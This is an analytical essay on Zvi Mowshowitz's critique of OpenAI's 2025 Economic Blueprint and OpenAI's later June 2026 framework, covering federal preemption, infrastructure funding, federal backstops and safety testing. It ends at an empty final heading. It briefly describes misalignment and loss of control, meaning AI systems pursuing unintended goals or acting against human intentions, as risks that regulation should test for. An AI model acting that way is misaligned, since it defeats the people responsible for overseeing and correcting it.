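# Zvi Mowshowitz's reading of OpenAI's Economic Blueprint

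## OpenAI's Economic Blueprint and the case it makes

Zvi Mowshowitz published the blog post *On the OpenAI Economic Blueprint* in January 2025, within days of the policy document it reviews. He agreed with most of what OpenAI asked the US government to do. He also concluded that OpenAI wanted public money and no enforced limits on its own behavior, and he thought the document's tone showed this more clearly than its proposals did.

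*AI in America: OpenAI's Economic Blueprint* (the Blueprint) is a 15-page set of proposals dated 13 January 2025. Mowshowitz writes the newsletter *Don't Worry About the Vase*, which in recent years has been mostly long surveys of AI news. He thinks advanced AI could well kill everyone, and he judges AI policy mainly by whether it lowers that risk. On most other economic questions he favors building things and making permits easier to get, so his disagreement with OpenAI is not about data centers or nuclear reactors.

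Chris Lehane, OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, signed the Blueprint's foreword. He is a political strategist who worked in the Clinton White House and later at Airbnb. He had been making much of the same case since the previous autumn, when he wrote an opinion piece for The Hill, a Washington newspaper. *Infrastructure is destiny in the AI era* includes several of the Blueprint's infrastructure ideas.

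OpenAI released the Blueprint in the week before Donald Trump succeeded Joe Biden on 20 January, so its real audience was the incoming administration. Nover (2025) reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had given $1 million to Trump's inaugural fund, as many other technology executives had, and that the company planned to tour several states to press for infrastructure investment.

In September 2024, less than four months before the Blueprint came out, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, an AI safety bill that OpenAI had opposed. The bill would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to write and follow safety plans against catastrophic harms, such as mass-casualty weapons or attacks on infrastructure, and would have let the state's attorney general sue them. OpenAI argued that the federal government should handle AI risks that bear on national security.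 Mowshowitz had defended the bill at length, and he says in his post that he had already dealt with much of this kind of rhetoric from OpenAI during that fight.

The veto stopped one bill, but any other state could still pass its own, so preemption comes up often below. Preemption is federal law overriding state law on the same matter. Congress can use it to replace state rules with a national one, or to bar states from acting while putting very little in place of their rules. Mowshowitz also calls one of OpenAI's proposals a safe harbor, though OpenAI does not use the term for it. A safe harbor is a rule that protects a company from other legal requirements if it meets stated conditions. Under American copyright law, for example, a website that hosts other people's uploads can escape liability for pirated material if, among other things, it takes the material down when the owner complains.

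OpenAI defines "frontier models" as "the most state-of-the-art large language models that lead on capability benchmarks." This definition is relative, so a model drops out of it as soon as better ones appear, whatever harm it can still do. OpenAI sets no threshold for training cost or computing power, whereas SB 1047 did.

### The argument at its strongest

OpenAI starts by arguing that chips, data, energy and talent decide which country leads in AI, and that demand for computing power and electricity already far exceeds supply. In *Infrastructure is Destiny* (2024), the paper behind much of the Blueprint, OpenAI attributes America's present lead to fiber-optic and cable networks laid decades ago. If that is right, which country leads in the 2030s depends on what gets built now.

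The worry is best founded when it comes to energy. In the 2024 paper, OpenAI pointed to China's recent approval of eleven nuclear reactors, but its later figures are better evidence. According to OpenAI's *Electrons Are Destiny* (2025), China added 429 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, about a third of total US capacity, and accounted for more than half of the world's growth in electricity that year, while the United States accounted for 12%. In Preqin's *Infrastructure in 2025* (2025), a survey of fund managers' views, Don Dimitrievich of the asset manager Nuveen, who has no stake in OpenAI's lobbying, also called power supply the constraint on large data centers. He added that investors would be left with a great deal of spare capacity if AI's promised gains did not arrive.

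Building on this scale takes outside capital, which can go elsewhere. OpenAI then argues that any money the United States fails to attract will flow to projects backed by China and extend the influence of the Chinese Communist Party.

OpenAI thinks this is more than an ordinary trade rivalry because it matters a great deal whose AI the world uses. It favors what it calls "democratic AI," which is built in a free market where developers and users have wide freedom as long as they follow clear standards and answer for breaking them. The term also means keeping governments from using AI to amass power, control their citizens or coerce other states. The moral case rests mostly on this last principle, which, as OpenAI words it, would apply to the US government as much as to China's.

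In announcing the Blueprint on its website, OpenAI (2025) also asked for rules that apply nationwide "rather than in a patchwork of state-by-state regulations." The company does not explain how a patchwork slows anyone down, but it can, because a developer trains one model and offers it to the whole country. If two states require different tests before release, the developer has to satisfy both or leave a market, so the strictest state in effect sets the rules for the whole country. A start-up may not be able to afford the lawyers that a giant company would use to manage this. Where the danger is a weapon, the federal government also has classified intelligence about who might build one, which state legislatures lack.

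Finally, OpenAI argues that the gains will spread well beyond the AI industry. The 2024 paper estimates what a single 5-gigawatt data center, a $100 billion project with 2 million AI chips, would do in each of twelve states. Once running, it would support 32,000 to 49,000 jobs, depending on the state, and add $16 billion to $20 billion a year to the state's economy. Only 4,000 of those jobs would be at the data center. The others come from an input-output model, a standard tool that follows a project's spending through local suppliers and shops but does not account for what the workers and money would have been doing otherwise. OpenAI itself supplied the model's key assumption, $40 billion in yearly revenue. Data Center Dynamics' *Here's the 5GW, 30 million sq ft data center pitch doc* describes the paper as something OpenAI showed the White House, and "pitch" is a fair description. A new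 data center of that size would surely bring jobs, but the number is much less certain than the paper's table, with figures down to the last dollar, suggests.

OpenAI divides the Blueprint into three parts. "Competitiveness and Security" deals with relations between the federal government and frontier model developers, and includes the request for preemption. "Rules of the Road" is about the people who use AI and what states can do to spread its benefits. "Infrastructure as Destiny" covers power, data, chips and the money to pay for them.

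The steps in the argument depend on each other less than OpenAI's prose implies. Someone can accept that America needs many more power plants and still want California to regulate AI safety. The Blueprint connects the two by claiming that countries are in a race and that regulation makes them lose. OpenAI cites a sum of money to support the first claim and a story about cars to support the second. Mowshowitz mocked both without checking them.

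### Where the $175 billion comes from

OpenAI writes in the Blueprint that an estimated $175 billion is "sitting in global funds awaiting investment in AI projects." Eight pages later, the Blueprint repeats the figure with a link to *Infrastructure is Destiny*, which has September 2024 on its cover and 9 October in its file name. *Infrastructure is Destiny* describes the $175 billion as being in "global infrastructure funds waiting to be committed," with no mention of AI projects.

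According to a footnote, the sum is based on reports from Houlihan Lokey, an investment bank, and Preqin, a company that tracks private investment funds. It adds up infrastructure funds in energy, renewable energy, telecommunications and utilities. The search criteria don't include AI or data centers, and a fund that raised its money for wind farms or phone masts would count toward the total.

OpenAI's description of the money changed over about four months. In The Hill, Lehane wrote of "global infrastructure funds" and called the number an outside estimate calculated for OpenAI. The company used the same description in *Comments to the NTIA on data center growth, resilience, and security*, a filing to a Commerce Department agency. In a November policy paper, OpenAI (2024) shortened it to money "currently sitting in global funds." The January Blueprint said the funds were awaiting AI projects,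 and OpenAI (2025) kept that sentence when it revised the Blueprint in February.

The figure is plausible as a measure of infrastructure money in general. Preqin's *Investors remain upbeat about private markets' performance and potential* (2024) put the uninvested cash in all infrastructure funds at $376 billion in mid-2024, so four large sectors could easily hold a little under half of it.

The claim about where the money would go otherwise is much harder to defend. OpenAI wrote in the 2024 paper that the money would go to either American-backed or Chinese-backed projects, and that "there is no third option." But by Preqin's count, over 90% of the money that infrastructure funds raised in the second quarter of 2024 was for North America and Europe. Private fundraising aimed at China, across all kinds of funds, had fallen to $3.4 billion, from a quarterly average of $45 billion between 2019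 and 2021. Investors were showing more interest in Asia-Pacific infrastructure, but that region includes Japan, India and Australia. Ivor Frischknecht of Sosteneo, a fund manager in the region, described a third option in Preqin's January 2025 survey. He said that if Trump cut the American subsidies for clean energy, capital would return to Europe and Asia-Pacific.

Investors were also already committing money. Good (2024) reported two months before the Blueprint that Brookfield and BlackRock, two of the largest investment managers, had signed agreements with technology companies such as Microsoft to fund and build energy infrastructure. By October 2025, OpenAI was writing in *Seizing the AI opportunity* (2025) about the returns on the "first $1 trillion" of AI infrastructure, more than five times the $175 billion.

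None of this weakens the point about Chinese power plants, but that point is separate from the one about capital. China added its 429 gigawatts in a year when private investors were moving away from the country, which is some reason to doubt that it needed the money OpenAI was warning about.

### The Red Flag Act

Lehane writes in his foreword that Britain had some of the earliest cars, but regulation stunted its industry. The Red Flag Act of 1865 required a flag bearer to walk ahead of "any car" and limited the car to 4 miles per hour. In his account, American officials welcomed the car and built roads for it, and the United States became the center of the world's auto industry.

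There were no modern cars in 1865. The first motor vehicle on British roads was a Benz imported in 1888, according to *The growth of motor traffic*, a chapter of *Traffic in Towns*. Parliament's 1865 Act regulated steam traction engines, which weighed up to 14 tons, hauled loads, plowed fields, and frightened horses in narrow lanes. John Agnew, who has studied the law's origins, found that the engines' users had themselves campaigned for a change in the rules. Under an 1861 law, opponents could ask the government for a "Banning Order" that kept engines off local roads in the daytime. In some districts a plowing engine could not legally drive from one field to the next. The 1865 Act lowered the speed limits to 4 miles per hour in the country and 2 in towns, and required a person with a red flag sixty yards in front. Agnew leaves open whether this was a sensible precaution for its time or an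 obstacle to progress.

Motor Sport's *Red Flag* points out that Parliament dropped the flag in 1878, ten years before that first Benz. But it kept the speed limits and the requirement that a person walk in front, and those rules did apply to cars. In January 1896 a village constable in Kent saw Walter Arnold's Benz go by at about 8 miles per hour, chased it, and caught it half an hour later. The court fined Arnold on four charges. Snopes' *Walter Arnold, January 1896* recounts how Arnold and another early motorist argued that the old laws did not cover their vehicles, and lost. Later in 1896 Parliament exempted vehicles under three tons and allowed them up to 14 miles per hour.

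So Lehane's story has some merit. For about eight years, rules that Parliament had written for one machine governed a very different one, and eight years would be a long time in AI. A careful version of the analogy would be a warning about laws that legislators are slow to update.

Sources disagree on whether the law stunted the industry. *Traffic in Towns* says it kept the car from taking root "for a few years," while Pope's *Atlas of British Social and Economic History Since c.1700* (1989) says the Act "was not important." The *Atlas* mostly points to British firms, which prized traditional engineering and technical quality over production methods and the market, while the large engineering companies stayed out of early car-making. A comparison across Europe also suggests that the law mattered little. Ville (1990), in *The Motor Vehicle Industry*, notes that historians explain Europe's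 lag behind America by cautious entrepreneurs or too small a market. All of Europe lagged, including France, its largest car producer, and some American states passed red flag laws of their own.

The American half of the story also has a problem, one more relevant to what OpenAI was asking for. OpenAI writes that the federal government helped the young car industry by "preempting a state-by-state tangle of roads and rules." Yet Ford was mass-producing cars by 1913, and Congress did not fund the interstate highways on a large scale until 1956. States still write most traffic law and license drivers. Congress did preempt the states on the safety design of cars in 1966, but the same statute gave the federal government power to impose binding safety standards on manufacturers. Under OpenAI's proposal, preemption for frontier models would instead come in return for joining a voluntary program.

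## The proposals Mowshowitz accepted and the ones he doubted

Preemption is one of more than twenty proposals in the Blueprint. Mowshowitz judged each one, often in a single line, and agreed with most. The table covers every proposal except the voluntary testing program that comes with preemption.

| What OpenAI proposed | His verdict | His reason |
|---|---|---|
| Threat briefings, help against cyber and CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) threats, secure facilities for testing | Yes | Basically everyone should agree |
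| Incentives to deploy AI products widely | Puzzled | Companies already do, unless foreign rules stop them |
| American safety standards that other countries respect | Suspicious | Good in principle, but here it looked like a way to block stricter rules |
| Carefully chosen disclosure requirements | Yes, in principle | Too vague to oppose; disclosure should mostly concern safety |
| Faster government adoption of AI | Yes | Good if the government can manage it |
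| An industry consortium on national security, and training programs | Yes | Wanted an antitrust exemption as well |
| Child-safety measures by developers | Objected | In effect a ban on open image models |
| Provenance data showing where AI images, video and audio come from | Yes | Broad agreement already |
| User control over personalization and personal data | Yes to the aim | Personalization is no business of the government |
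| AI literacy programs | No | They never work, but do little damage |
| User responsibility for harm | Yes | Provided that developers stay responsible too |
| Training on publicly available data | Yes | Probably legal already |
| Digitizing government records | Mostly yes | Worth doing anyway, though many should stay offline |
| A Compact for AI among allies | Doubtful | Saw no need for it and feared handouts |
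| AI economic zones with fast permits | Half | Second best to faster permits everywhere |
| Research labs tied to local industries | No | Pork-barrel spending |
| A national AI education strategy | No | Better to use AI to change education itself |
| Computing power for scientists | Doubtful | They can buy their own |
| New energy technology | Yes | More power is good |
| Federal money and faster approval for power lines | Yes to approval | Doubted that money was the bottleneck |
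| Federal backstops | Confused | Could not tell what they added |

The security proposals are the easiest to defend. To find out whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, a tester has to know which facts are dangerous, and the government classifies many of them. Mowshowitz supported OpenAI's requests for high-level results from tests of American and foreign models, advice on protecting the company's secrets, and access to classified computing clusters.

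Mowshowitz wanted more from the consortium than OpenAI did. Antitrust law makes it risky for competitors to agree on how they will run their businesses, so he suggested an exemption for this kind of cooperation. He also said companies should be free to agree to slow down or pause for safety, a possibility OpenAI does not raise.

David Robusto reviewed the Blueprint the same week for Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group that favors AI safeguards, and came to a similar judgment. In *Star-Spangled AI* he called it "one part policy and two parts politics," but thought most of the concrete suggestions were common sense. His three favorites were action against AI-generated child sexual abuse material, the economic zones, and closer work between AI developers and national security agencies. Mowshowitz was just as keen on the national security work, tolerated the zones, and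 seriously objected to the child-safety proposals.

Robusto took the clause about users to mean that they should bear "primary liability" for any harm. Mowshowitz hated the words "in exchange for having so much freedom," but he noticed that OpenAI wants the rules to cover users "as well as" the people building the technology. His reading is more accurate, since OpenAI does not rank the two groups.

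### Power and permits

Mowshowitz's general rule for the infrastructure proposals is that it is great for the government to help get more electrical power, but "having the government do the other stuff is probably not its job."

This reflects Mowshowitz's view that construction is held up by permits, which private money cannot replace. A company that wants to build a power plant or a transmission line may need permits from several levels of government. In his view, only the government can fix that, and it can do so cheaply, whereas paying for things that investors would have funded anyway is a handout. In *OpenAI #11*, a March 2025 post on the company's next set of proposals, he wrote that private industry "is happy to make these investments if we clear the way." His one exception was chip-making, where he thought the government would have to pay.

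Mowshowitz accepted the economic zones as a partial solution. Governments would set them up with industry and issue permits in them much faster for projects such as solar arrays, wind farms and nuclear reactors. He asked why the government shouldn't speed up permits in general, and answered that it "can't and won't." Robusto had fewer reservations. He pointed out that permits can delay critical energy infrastructure by months or years, and praised a recent Biden executive order that encouraged AI construction on federal land while reserving space for smaller companies and promoting clean energy.

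OpenAI later moved toward the general reform that Mowshowitz preferred. In October 2025 Lehane wrote to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, asking for a national target of 100 gigawatts of new energy capacity a year, about twice what the country added in 2024. To meet that target, Lehane (2025) asked for faster permits under the Clean Water Act and the Clean Air Act, and quicker environmental reviews for projects that use federal land or money.

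Power lines are a good test of Mowshowitz's rule, because OpenAI asked for both "dramatically increased federal spending" and faster approval. He said he could be convinced that money was the bottleneck. Lehane notes that the Cardinal-Hickory Creek transmission line in the Midwest took 13 years to complete. He blames the slow growth of the network on long permitting timelines, but also on high upfront costs and fragmented regional investment. He adds that lead times for critical equipment now often exceed two years. Faster permits would not make transformers arrive sooner, so permitting can't be the only bottleneck. It is less clear that taxpayers should pay for more transformer factories, since manufacturers with a two-year backlog already have a good reason to expand.

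Mowshowitz was more relaxed about energy subsidies. He thought Altman clearly wanted public money for Helion, a fusion company Altman has backed, and said he was basically fine with that.

### Research, schools and allies

Mowshowitz's clearest misreading concerns the proposed regional research labs, such as a center for AI in agriculture in Kansas. He called them "pork barrel spending" and "an attempt to pick our pockets." But OpenAI proposed to create them by "requiring AI companies to provide meaningful amounts of compute to public universities," so companies like OpenAI would apparently bear the cost. This is the only place in the Blueprint where OpenAI writes of requiring AI companies to do anything.

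By March, Mowshowitz had noticed this, writing that the idea "seems to be a tax on AI companies payable to universities" and that it made no economic sense. He still opposed the labs, but for nearly the opposite reason. OpenAI's wording leaves a little room for his first reading, because it does not rule out payment to the companies for the computing time, though "requiring" would be an odd word for a sale.

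His suspicion fits a separate proposal better. OpenAI wanted the government to invest in computing power and data for scientists, for instance by funding the National AI Research Resource, a federal program that gives researchers access to both. Mowshowitz asked why scientists can't buy AI the way everyone else does, and guessed that the aim was to give OpenAI business. In a later submission to the White House on speeding up science, OpenAI compared computing power to particle accelerators and telescopes. That comparison doesn't answer his question. Governments pay for accelerators because no single laboratory could afford one, but a laboratory can rent computing power by the hour, so the government could give scientists larger grants and let them choose a supplier.

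Mowshowitz says that AI literacy programs "never, ever work," but neither he nor OpenAI cites evidence on whether they do. OpenAI's stated purpose for the programs is surprisingly narrow, which is to help people choose their own preferences when they personalize AI tools.

The national education strategy was a single sentence in January, and OpenAI expanded it in its February update. Families could use 529 plans, which are tax-favored savings accounts for education, to pay for training as electricians, construction workers or AI researchers. Governments would encourage companies to plan training with unions and community colleges, and schools would be able to buy AI tools faster. In March, Mowshowitz accepted the 529 proposal but wanted little beyond it, because he thinks government retraining schemes fail and the private sector can do the job better. Faster purchasing by schools would help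 OpenAI sell its products, and it is at least a small step toward using AI to transform education, which Mowshowitz had asked for in January.

Mowshowitz warmed to the Compact for AI, a proposed agreement under which the United States and its allies would make it easier for each other to get capital and supplies for AI infrastructure, and would adopt some common security standards. In January he didn't see why anyone needed it, and worried that it would let Altman build in the United Arab Emirates. By March he thought it was vague but pointed in a good direction. He was right that Altman wanted to build in the Emirates; OpenAI announced a large data center project in Abu Dhabi that May.

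Mowshowitz also seems to have misunderstood a clause about creators. OpenAI wants AI to learn from publicly available information "while also protecting creators from unauthorized digital replicas." He assumed this meant stopping models from repeating their training data. In copyright policy, a digital replica usually means a realistic imitation of a person's voice or appearance. On that reading, the clause would protect a singer from a fake recording but do nothing for a novelist who objects to a company training a model on her books.

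### Open image models

One of OpenAI's child-safety proposals is that AI companies and developers should "take steps to prevent downstream developers from using their models" to generate child sexual abuse material. Mowshowitz writes that this is "effectively a call to ban open source image models," and that he wishes it were not so.

When a company releases an open model, anyone can download it, run it on their own computer, and strip out the filters or retrain the model to ignore them. The company cannot take the model back or see what people make with it. Mowshowitz knows of no way to release an open image model without someone using it for this purpose, and he doesn't expect anyone to find one. A developer with a duty to prevent all such use could therefore comply only by keeping its model closed. This would have required little change from OpenAI, whose image models were already closed.

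The argument works if the duty is absolute, but OpenAI did not write an absolute duty. A developer can take steps that only partly succeed, such as removing sexual images from the training data so that the model is worse at producing them. Elsewhere in the Blueprint, OpenAI asks for export policies that "preserve a vibrant and innovative open-source community," though this is weaker evidence because the passage is about frontier language models. OpenAI also tells companies to encourage "policy solutions that prevent the creation and distribution" of the material, which a legislature could turn into the kind of duty Mowshowitz had in mind. OpenAI did not ask for a ban, but his worry about how a law might turn out is reasonable.

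A law can also regulate the images without regulating the models that generate them. Robusto wanted OpenAI to address sexual images of adults made without their consent as well. He recommended two bills, including the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which became law in May 2025. It punishes people who publish such images and requires websites to remove them on request, but places no duty on developers of image models.

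A company that tests whether its model will produce abuse material risks breaking the law if it does. Lehane, writing for OpenAI, next asked the Justice Department to give companies immunity for such tests, provided they work under strict containment and follow approved procedures. The developer of an open model could run the same tests before release.

### Federal backstops

At the end of the Blueprint, OpenAI asks for "federal backstops for high-value AI public works." A federal backstop is a government promise that lowers the risk of a private investment. Mowshowitz wrote that if this meant more than building power plants, transmission lines and batteries, he was confused about what OpenAI was proposing.

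OpenAI does name two tools, offtake purchase commitments and credit enhancements. In an offtake purchase commitment, the government agrees in advance to buy what a project will produce, such as electricity from an unbuilt reactor, so the builder can borrow against that income. In a credit enhancement, such as a loan guarantee, the government takes on part of the lender's risk, so the lender charges less interest. Both can cost the government little if the project does well and a great deal if it fails.

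So the Blueprint does say how the government would help, but Mowshowitz asked a good question about what it would be helping to build. OpenAI's only example is new energy sources for data centers, and "AI public works" could easily include the data centers too. OpenAI justifies the backstops by saying that private markets alone may not be able to pay for all the infrastructure, but two pages earlier it describes $175 billion as waiting to be invested. Both could be true if the need is far larger than $175 billion, but then losing the $175 billion to China would matter less than OpenAI suggests.

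In his October letter, Lehane asked for public money in more detail. The Advanced Manufacturing Investment Credit lets companies that build chip factories subtract part of the cost from their taxes, and he wanted Congress to extend it to grid equipment, AI server production and AI data centers. He also asked for grants, loans or loan guarantees for manufacturers, to expand the supply of goods such as transformers, copper and rare earths. Tom's Hardware described OpenAI as seeking federal support, "just not for itself directly." That description is fair for the loans but not for the tax credit. Lehane put the investment in OpenAI's announced Stargate data center sites at over $400 billion in three years. If all of that qualified, every ten percentage points of credit would be worth $40 billion to OpenAI or to partners who could then charge it less.

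Nine days after the letter, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, told The Wall Street Journal that a government guarantee could "drop the cost of the financing" and let the company take on more debt. Common Dreams reported that when the interviewer asked whether she meant a "federal backstop for chip investment," she answered "Exactly." She retreated within hours. *OpenAI Floats Federal Support for AI Infrastructure* (Wheeler, 2025) quotes her revised statement that building industrial capacity requires "the private sector and government playing their part."

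Altman responded the next day. "We do not have or want government guarantees for OpenAI data centers," he wrote, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Says OpenAI Doesn't Want a Government Bailout for AI* (2025). He made an exception for chip factories, as Gizmodo's *Why Is the AI Czar Already Saying OpenAI Won't Get a Bailout?* noted. A day later, administration officials said they were not considering a backstop, Bloomberg reported.

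Altman's denial is consistent with the October letter, in which Lehane wanted guarantees only for manufacturers. It is harder to reconcile with the Blueprint, which proposed credit enhancements for AI infrastructure in general, a clause OpenAI kept in its February update. Altman ended up close to Mowshowitz's position from March, when Mowshowitz called credit enhancements "an unnecessary handout" except in chip-making. But Mowshowitz had said the same about tax incentives, and Altman's statement on guarantees did not withdraw the request for a data center tax credit.

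Albergotti (2025), in *Why OpenAI won't need a government bailout*, thought it unlikely that OpenAI would ever need rescuing, and argued that no technology company is too big to fail in the way that banks were. Senator Elizabeth Warren was less sure, and in January 2026 she wrote to Altman asking when OpenAI would seek a bailout. Her office pointed to reported losses of $13.5 billion in the first half of 2025.

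Later in 2026 Altman suggested a different arrangement, in which OpenAI and other leading AI companies would each give a 5% stake to a public wealth fund. *OpenAI wants to give us 5% of its success*, a commentary on the Financial Times report of the plan, called it a bad bargain for the public. In a discussion published by the Council on Foreign Relations, Sebastian Mallaby took the offer as a sign of financial weakness and thought it was meant to show the market that the government was on Altman's side. If he is right, lenders might expect a government rescue even though the government had never promised one.

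## Voluntary testing in exchange for relief from state safety laws

Mowshowitz's main policy objection was to the voluntary testing program. On page 8 of the Blueprint, OpenAI suggests "a defined, voluntary pathway" for companies that develop large language models. They would work with federal agencies to "define model evaluations, test models, and exchange information" in support of the companies' own safeguards. In return, companies that joined would get "preemption from state-by-state regulations," but only for "the types of risks that the same national security agencies would handle."

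Mowshowitz called the arrangement "a fully optional safe harbor," which describes it better than OpenAI's term, preemption. When Congress preempts a state rule, the rule normally stops applying to everyone, but here it would still apply to companies that didn't join. He pointed out that joining is voluntary and that the tests are meant to help the company, not to find out whether a model is "a responsible thing to release." A company that joins can use its membership as a defense against state requirements. The federal government would therefore add no duties of its own and would remove state duties for companies that joined, which he called "actively less than zero Federal regulations on safety."

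Mowshowitz thought a common national standard was clearly desirable, and he wanted the government to help evaluate models. But he objected that a voluntary program could not be the country's entire safety plan, and he saw nothing else being proposed.

OpenAI's proposal would have changed the law very little in January 2025, because SB 1047 had been vetoed and no state yet required developers to plan against catastrophic risks from frontier models. "Less than zero" describes the effect it would have had once a state imposed such a requirement, as California did that September.

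### What would bind a company

Suppose a state requires every frontier developer to publish a plan for preventing its models from helping anyone make a biological weapon, and to report serious incidents to the state. Suppose Congress then enacts OpenAI's proposal as worded, and a federal agency starts testing models for biological risk.

A company that declines voluntary testing has no obligations to the federal government under the arrangement, but state law still requires it to publish its safety plan and report incidents, and it remains subject to any penalties the state has set.

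A company that joins in good faith helps the agency design a test, lets it examine each new model, and passes on what it learns. In return, the state's rules on plans and reporting no longer apply to the company. If the test shows that a model would significantly help someone make a weapon, the company would probably do something, but neither OpenAI's wording nor any law would require it to delay the release, fix the model or tell the public.

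OpenAI sets no minimum level of cooperation, so as written, a company that joins the program but only sends someone to meetings and submits last year's model for testing gets the same exemption as a diligent one. Mowshowitz assumed that companies could ignore the program "when inconvenient." That goes a little beyond the text, since Congress could easily write conditions into a statute, such as testing every new model before release, though OpenAI did not ask for any.

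OpenAI also does not say who would decide whether a company had taken part, or whether a company that quit after a bad result would be subject to state law again. The proposal leaves unclear whether an agency "handles" a risk by running a few tests for it, and whether "regulations" includes ordinary state liability law, under which victims could sue after a disaster.

The proposal's incentive to join comes from state laws. The exemption is worth nothing if no state regulates bioweapon risk, and a company gains more by joining when state laws are stricter. A demanding federal program could use this incentive to get reluctant companies to do substantial work, but only if the government could reject or expel them. The government would also have been granting exemptions for something it partly had already. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute, part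 of the Commerce Department, access to major new models before release, without receiving an exemption in return.

The exemption covers only risks that national security agencies would handle, a limit Mowshowitz does not discuss. States could still regulate hiring software, chatbots for children or the water use of data centers. This is a real concession, but it would not reassure him, because the exemption still includes biological weapons and large cyberattacks, which are among the AI risks he most wants governments to regulate.

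### Why OpenAI wanted a federal program

OpenAI's point that only the federal government has classified knowledge of threats is a good argument for federal testing, but a weaker one for removing the duties states impose on companies. A state official needs no security clearance to check whether a company has published a safety plan, or to fine it for hiding a theft. Incident reports are a harder case, because a report on a bioweapon attempt might contain details that should not go to fifty state offices. Congress could have companies send those reports to a federal agency instead, so they would still have a duty to report.

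OpenAI's other worry, that state rules would conflict, was reasonable in early 2025, when nobody knew what the states would pass, but it has held up less well since. By June 2026, the company was writing in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) that California, New York and Illinois had developed "harmonized approaches" with common requirements. The states' reporting deadlines differ, but a company that meets the shortest one meets them all.

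Page 7 of the Blueprint also supports Mowshowitz's suspicion that OpenAI wanted American standards partly as protection against stricter rules abroad. OpenAI asks there for alternatives to a "growing patchwork of state and international regulations," which puts foreign safety laws in the same category as Californian ones.

### Which risks OpenAI mentions

Mowshowitz complained that by page 7 OpenAI had not mentioned "even the possibility of any downside risks at all, let alone existential risks." Taken literally, this is wrong. In the foreword, Lehane writes of "minimizing its harms." On page 7 OpenAI lists misuse by criminals, terrorists and states, as well as industrial espionage and new cyber threats. On page 8, where the concrete proposals begin, it adds chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats.

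Mowshowitz is right that OpenAI does not discuss misalignment, loss of control or human extinction. Misalignment means AI systems pursuing goals their developers did not intend, and loss of control means systems acting against human intentions in ways people cannot correct. In each of OpenAI's examples, people cause the harm by misusing or stealing an AI system. The closest the company comes to discussing the missing risks is a reference to "other risks that are heightened by increasingly powerful models."

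OpenAI was well aware of this kind of danger. On page 7, the Blueprint calls OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, an internal safety policy, "sector-leading." That policy already tracked model autonomy as a risk category, alongside cyber and CBRN.

Preemption would remove states' authority only over risks that national security agencies handle, and OpenAI gave those agencies no clear role in preventing loss of control. On a narrow reading, a state could still have required every developer to plan against loss of control, the danger Mowshowitz fears most.

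### The June 2026 framework

OpenAI's position had changed a good deal by 2 June 2026, when it published *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (the June 2026 framework). OpenAI wanted Congress to build on three state laws (California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315) and then preempt state laws on the same risks, an approach it calls "reverse federalism." The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the renamed AI Safety Institute, would handle federal testing.

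| | The Blueprint, January 2025 | The June 2026 framework |
|---|---|---|
| Federal testing | Voluntary | Mandatory before release for the most capable models, once CAISI has the capacity |
| A bad test result | No provision | CAISI recommends fixes but cannot block release; the developer publishes the findings and its response |
| A late test result | No provision | The developer may release the model without penalty |
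| Audits | No provision | Annual, by an independent third party |
| Incident reports | No provision | Mandatory for critical safety incidents |
| Safe harbor | In effect, for companies that join | No blanket safe harbor from liability |
| State law | Preemption for companies that join, on risks the agencies handle | Preemption for all developers, on "the same frontier safety risks" |
| Loss of control and misalignment | No mention | Developers must evaluate both |

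Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, called the blueprint "a highly reasonable document, well exceeding expectations." He still disliked preemption, but this time companies would accept binding duties and outside auditors in exchange, and they would remain liable for severe harms. He thought the proposal could be the "Minimum Viable Deal that someone trying not to die could consider accepting" if the details were good. He also strongly agreed with giving the job to CAISI, a civilian body, rather than to the National Security Agency (NSA).

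Mowshowitz had five concerns about the deal. The first was that fines of a million dollars mean nothing to companies this large, and he doubted that even billions would be enough unless the government could force a company to comply. The second was that federal officials might not enforce the law, or might enforce it against only some companies. Third, he expected Congress to water down state laws that were already weak compromises, so OpenAI's opening offer might be the best one. Fourth, he worried that a broad ban on state laws about "frontier risk" would last even if Congress never acted again, leaving states free to pass bad AI laws but not the ones that mattered. He also worried that people would decide the problem was solved.

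Mowshowitz's concern about the scope of preemption is the most useful for judging later bills, because he said how much preemption he would accept. He thought it fine, even good, to stop states from duplicating federal rules on audits, safety plans and transparency, but he did not want Congress to bar states from regulating the subject altogether.

Mowshowitz was not very worried about CAISI's inability to block a release. He wrote that if a test came back "flashing red," the national security agencies and the White House would step in with or without specific authority, and the major developers would take the hint.

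In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary on the framework for the Institute for Security and Technology, Fatima Faisal Khan is much less comfortable with this. She writes that "mandatory" here quietly becomes closer to "advisory." She thinks reputational pressure from published findings and possible liability afterward are workable for most harms. For a catastrophe, she considers this reliance the weakest point in the design, because a lawsuit cannot undo one. The rule on late results makes the problem worse, since testing would bind companies least when CAISI was busiest. She suggests giving CAISI a limited extension instead of letting the release go ahead automatically.

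According to the Office of Representative Trahan (2026), CAISI's appropriation was $15 million a year, and a draft bill would have raised it to $100 million. Khan thought that even with $100 million, CAISI would struggle to hire experts, because AI companies can pay them far more.

She also warned about timing. Congress can preempt state laws the day a bill passes, but CAISI will need years to develop tests for loss of control, which has no agreed measure. If preemption comes early, the state rules disappear before their replacement works. OpenAI writes that Congress should preempt the states "with this comprehensive federal framework in place," so the stated order is right. But it also postpones mandatory testing until CAISI is ready, gives no date for that, and doesn't say whether preemption must wait too.

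Khan called "no blanket safe harbors" a stance on liability rather than a standard. A court would need to know whether following all the federal rules protected a company from lawsuits or only counted as evidence that it had been careful. OpenAI doesn't say which, and an answer that favored companies would restore much of the safe harbor Mowshowitz objected to in the Blueprint.

Anthropic published a competing proposal eight days after OpenAI's. Khan compares Anthropic's proposal to the way the Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft, because it would let the government block or reverse the release of a model that failed its tests.

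### The law in late 2026

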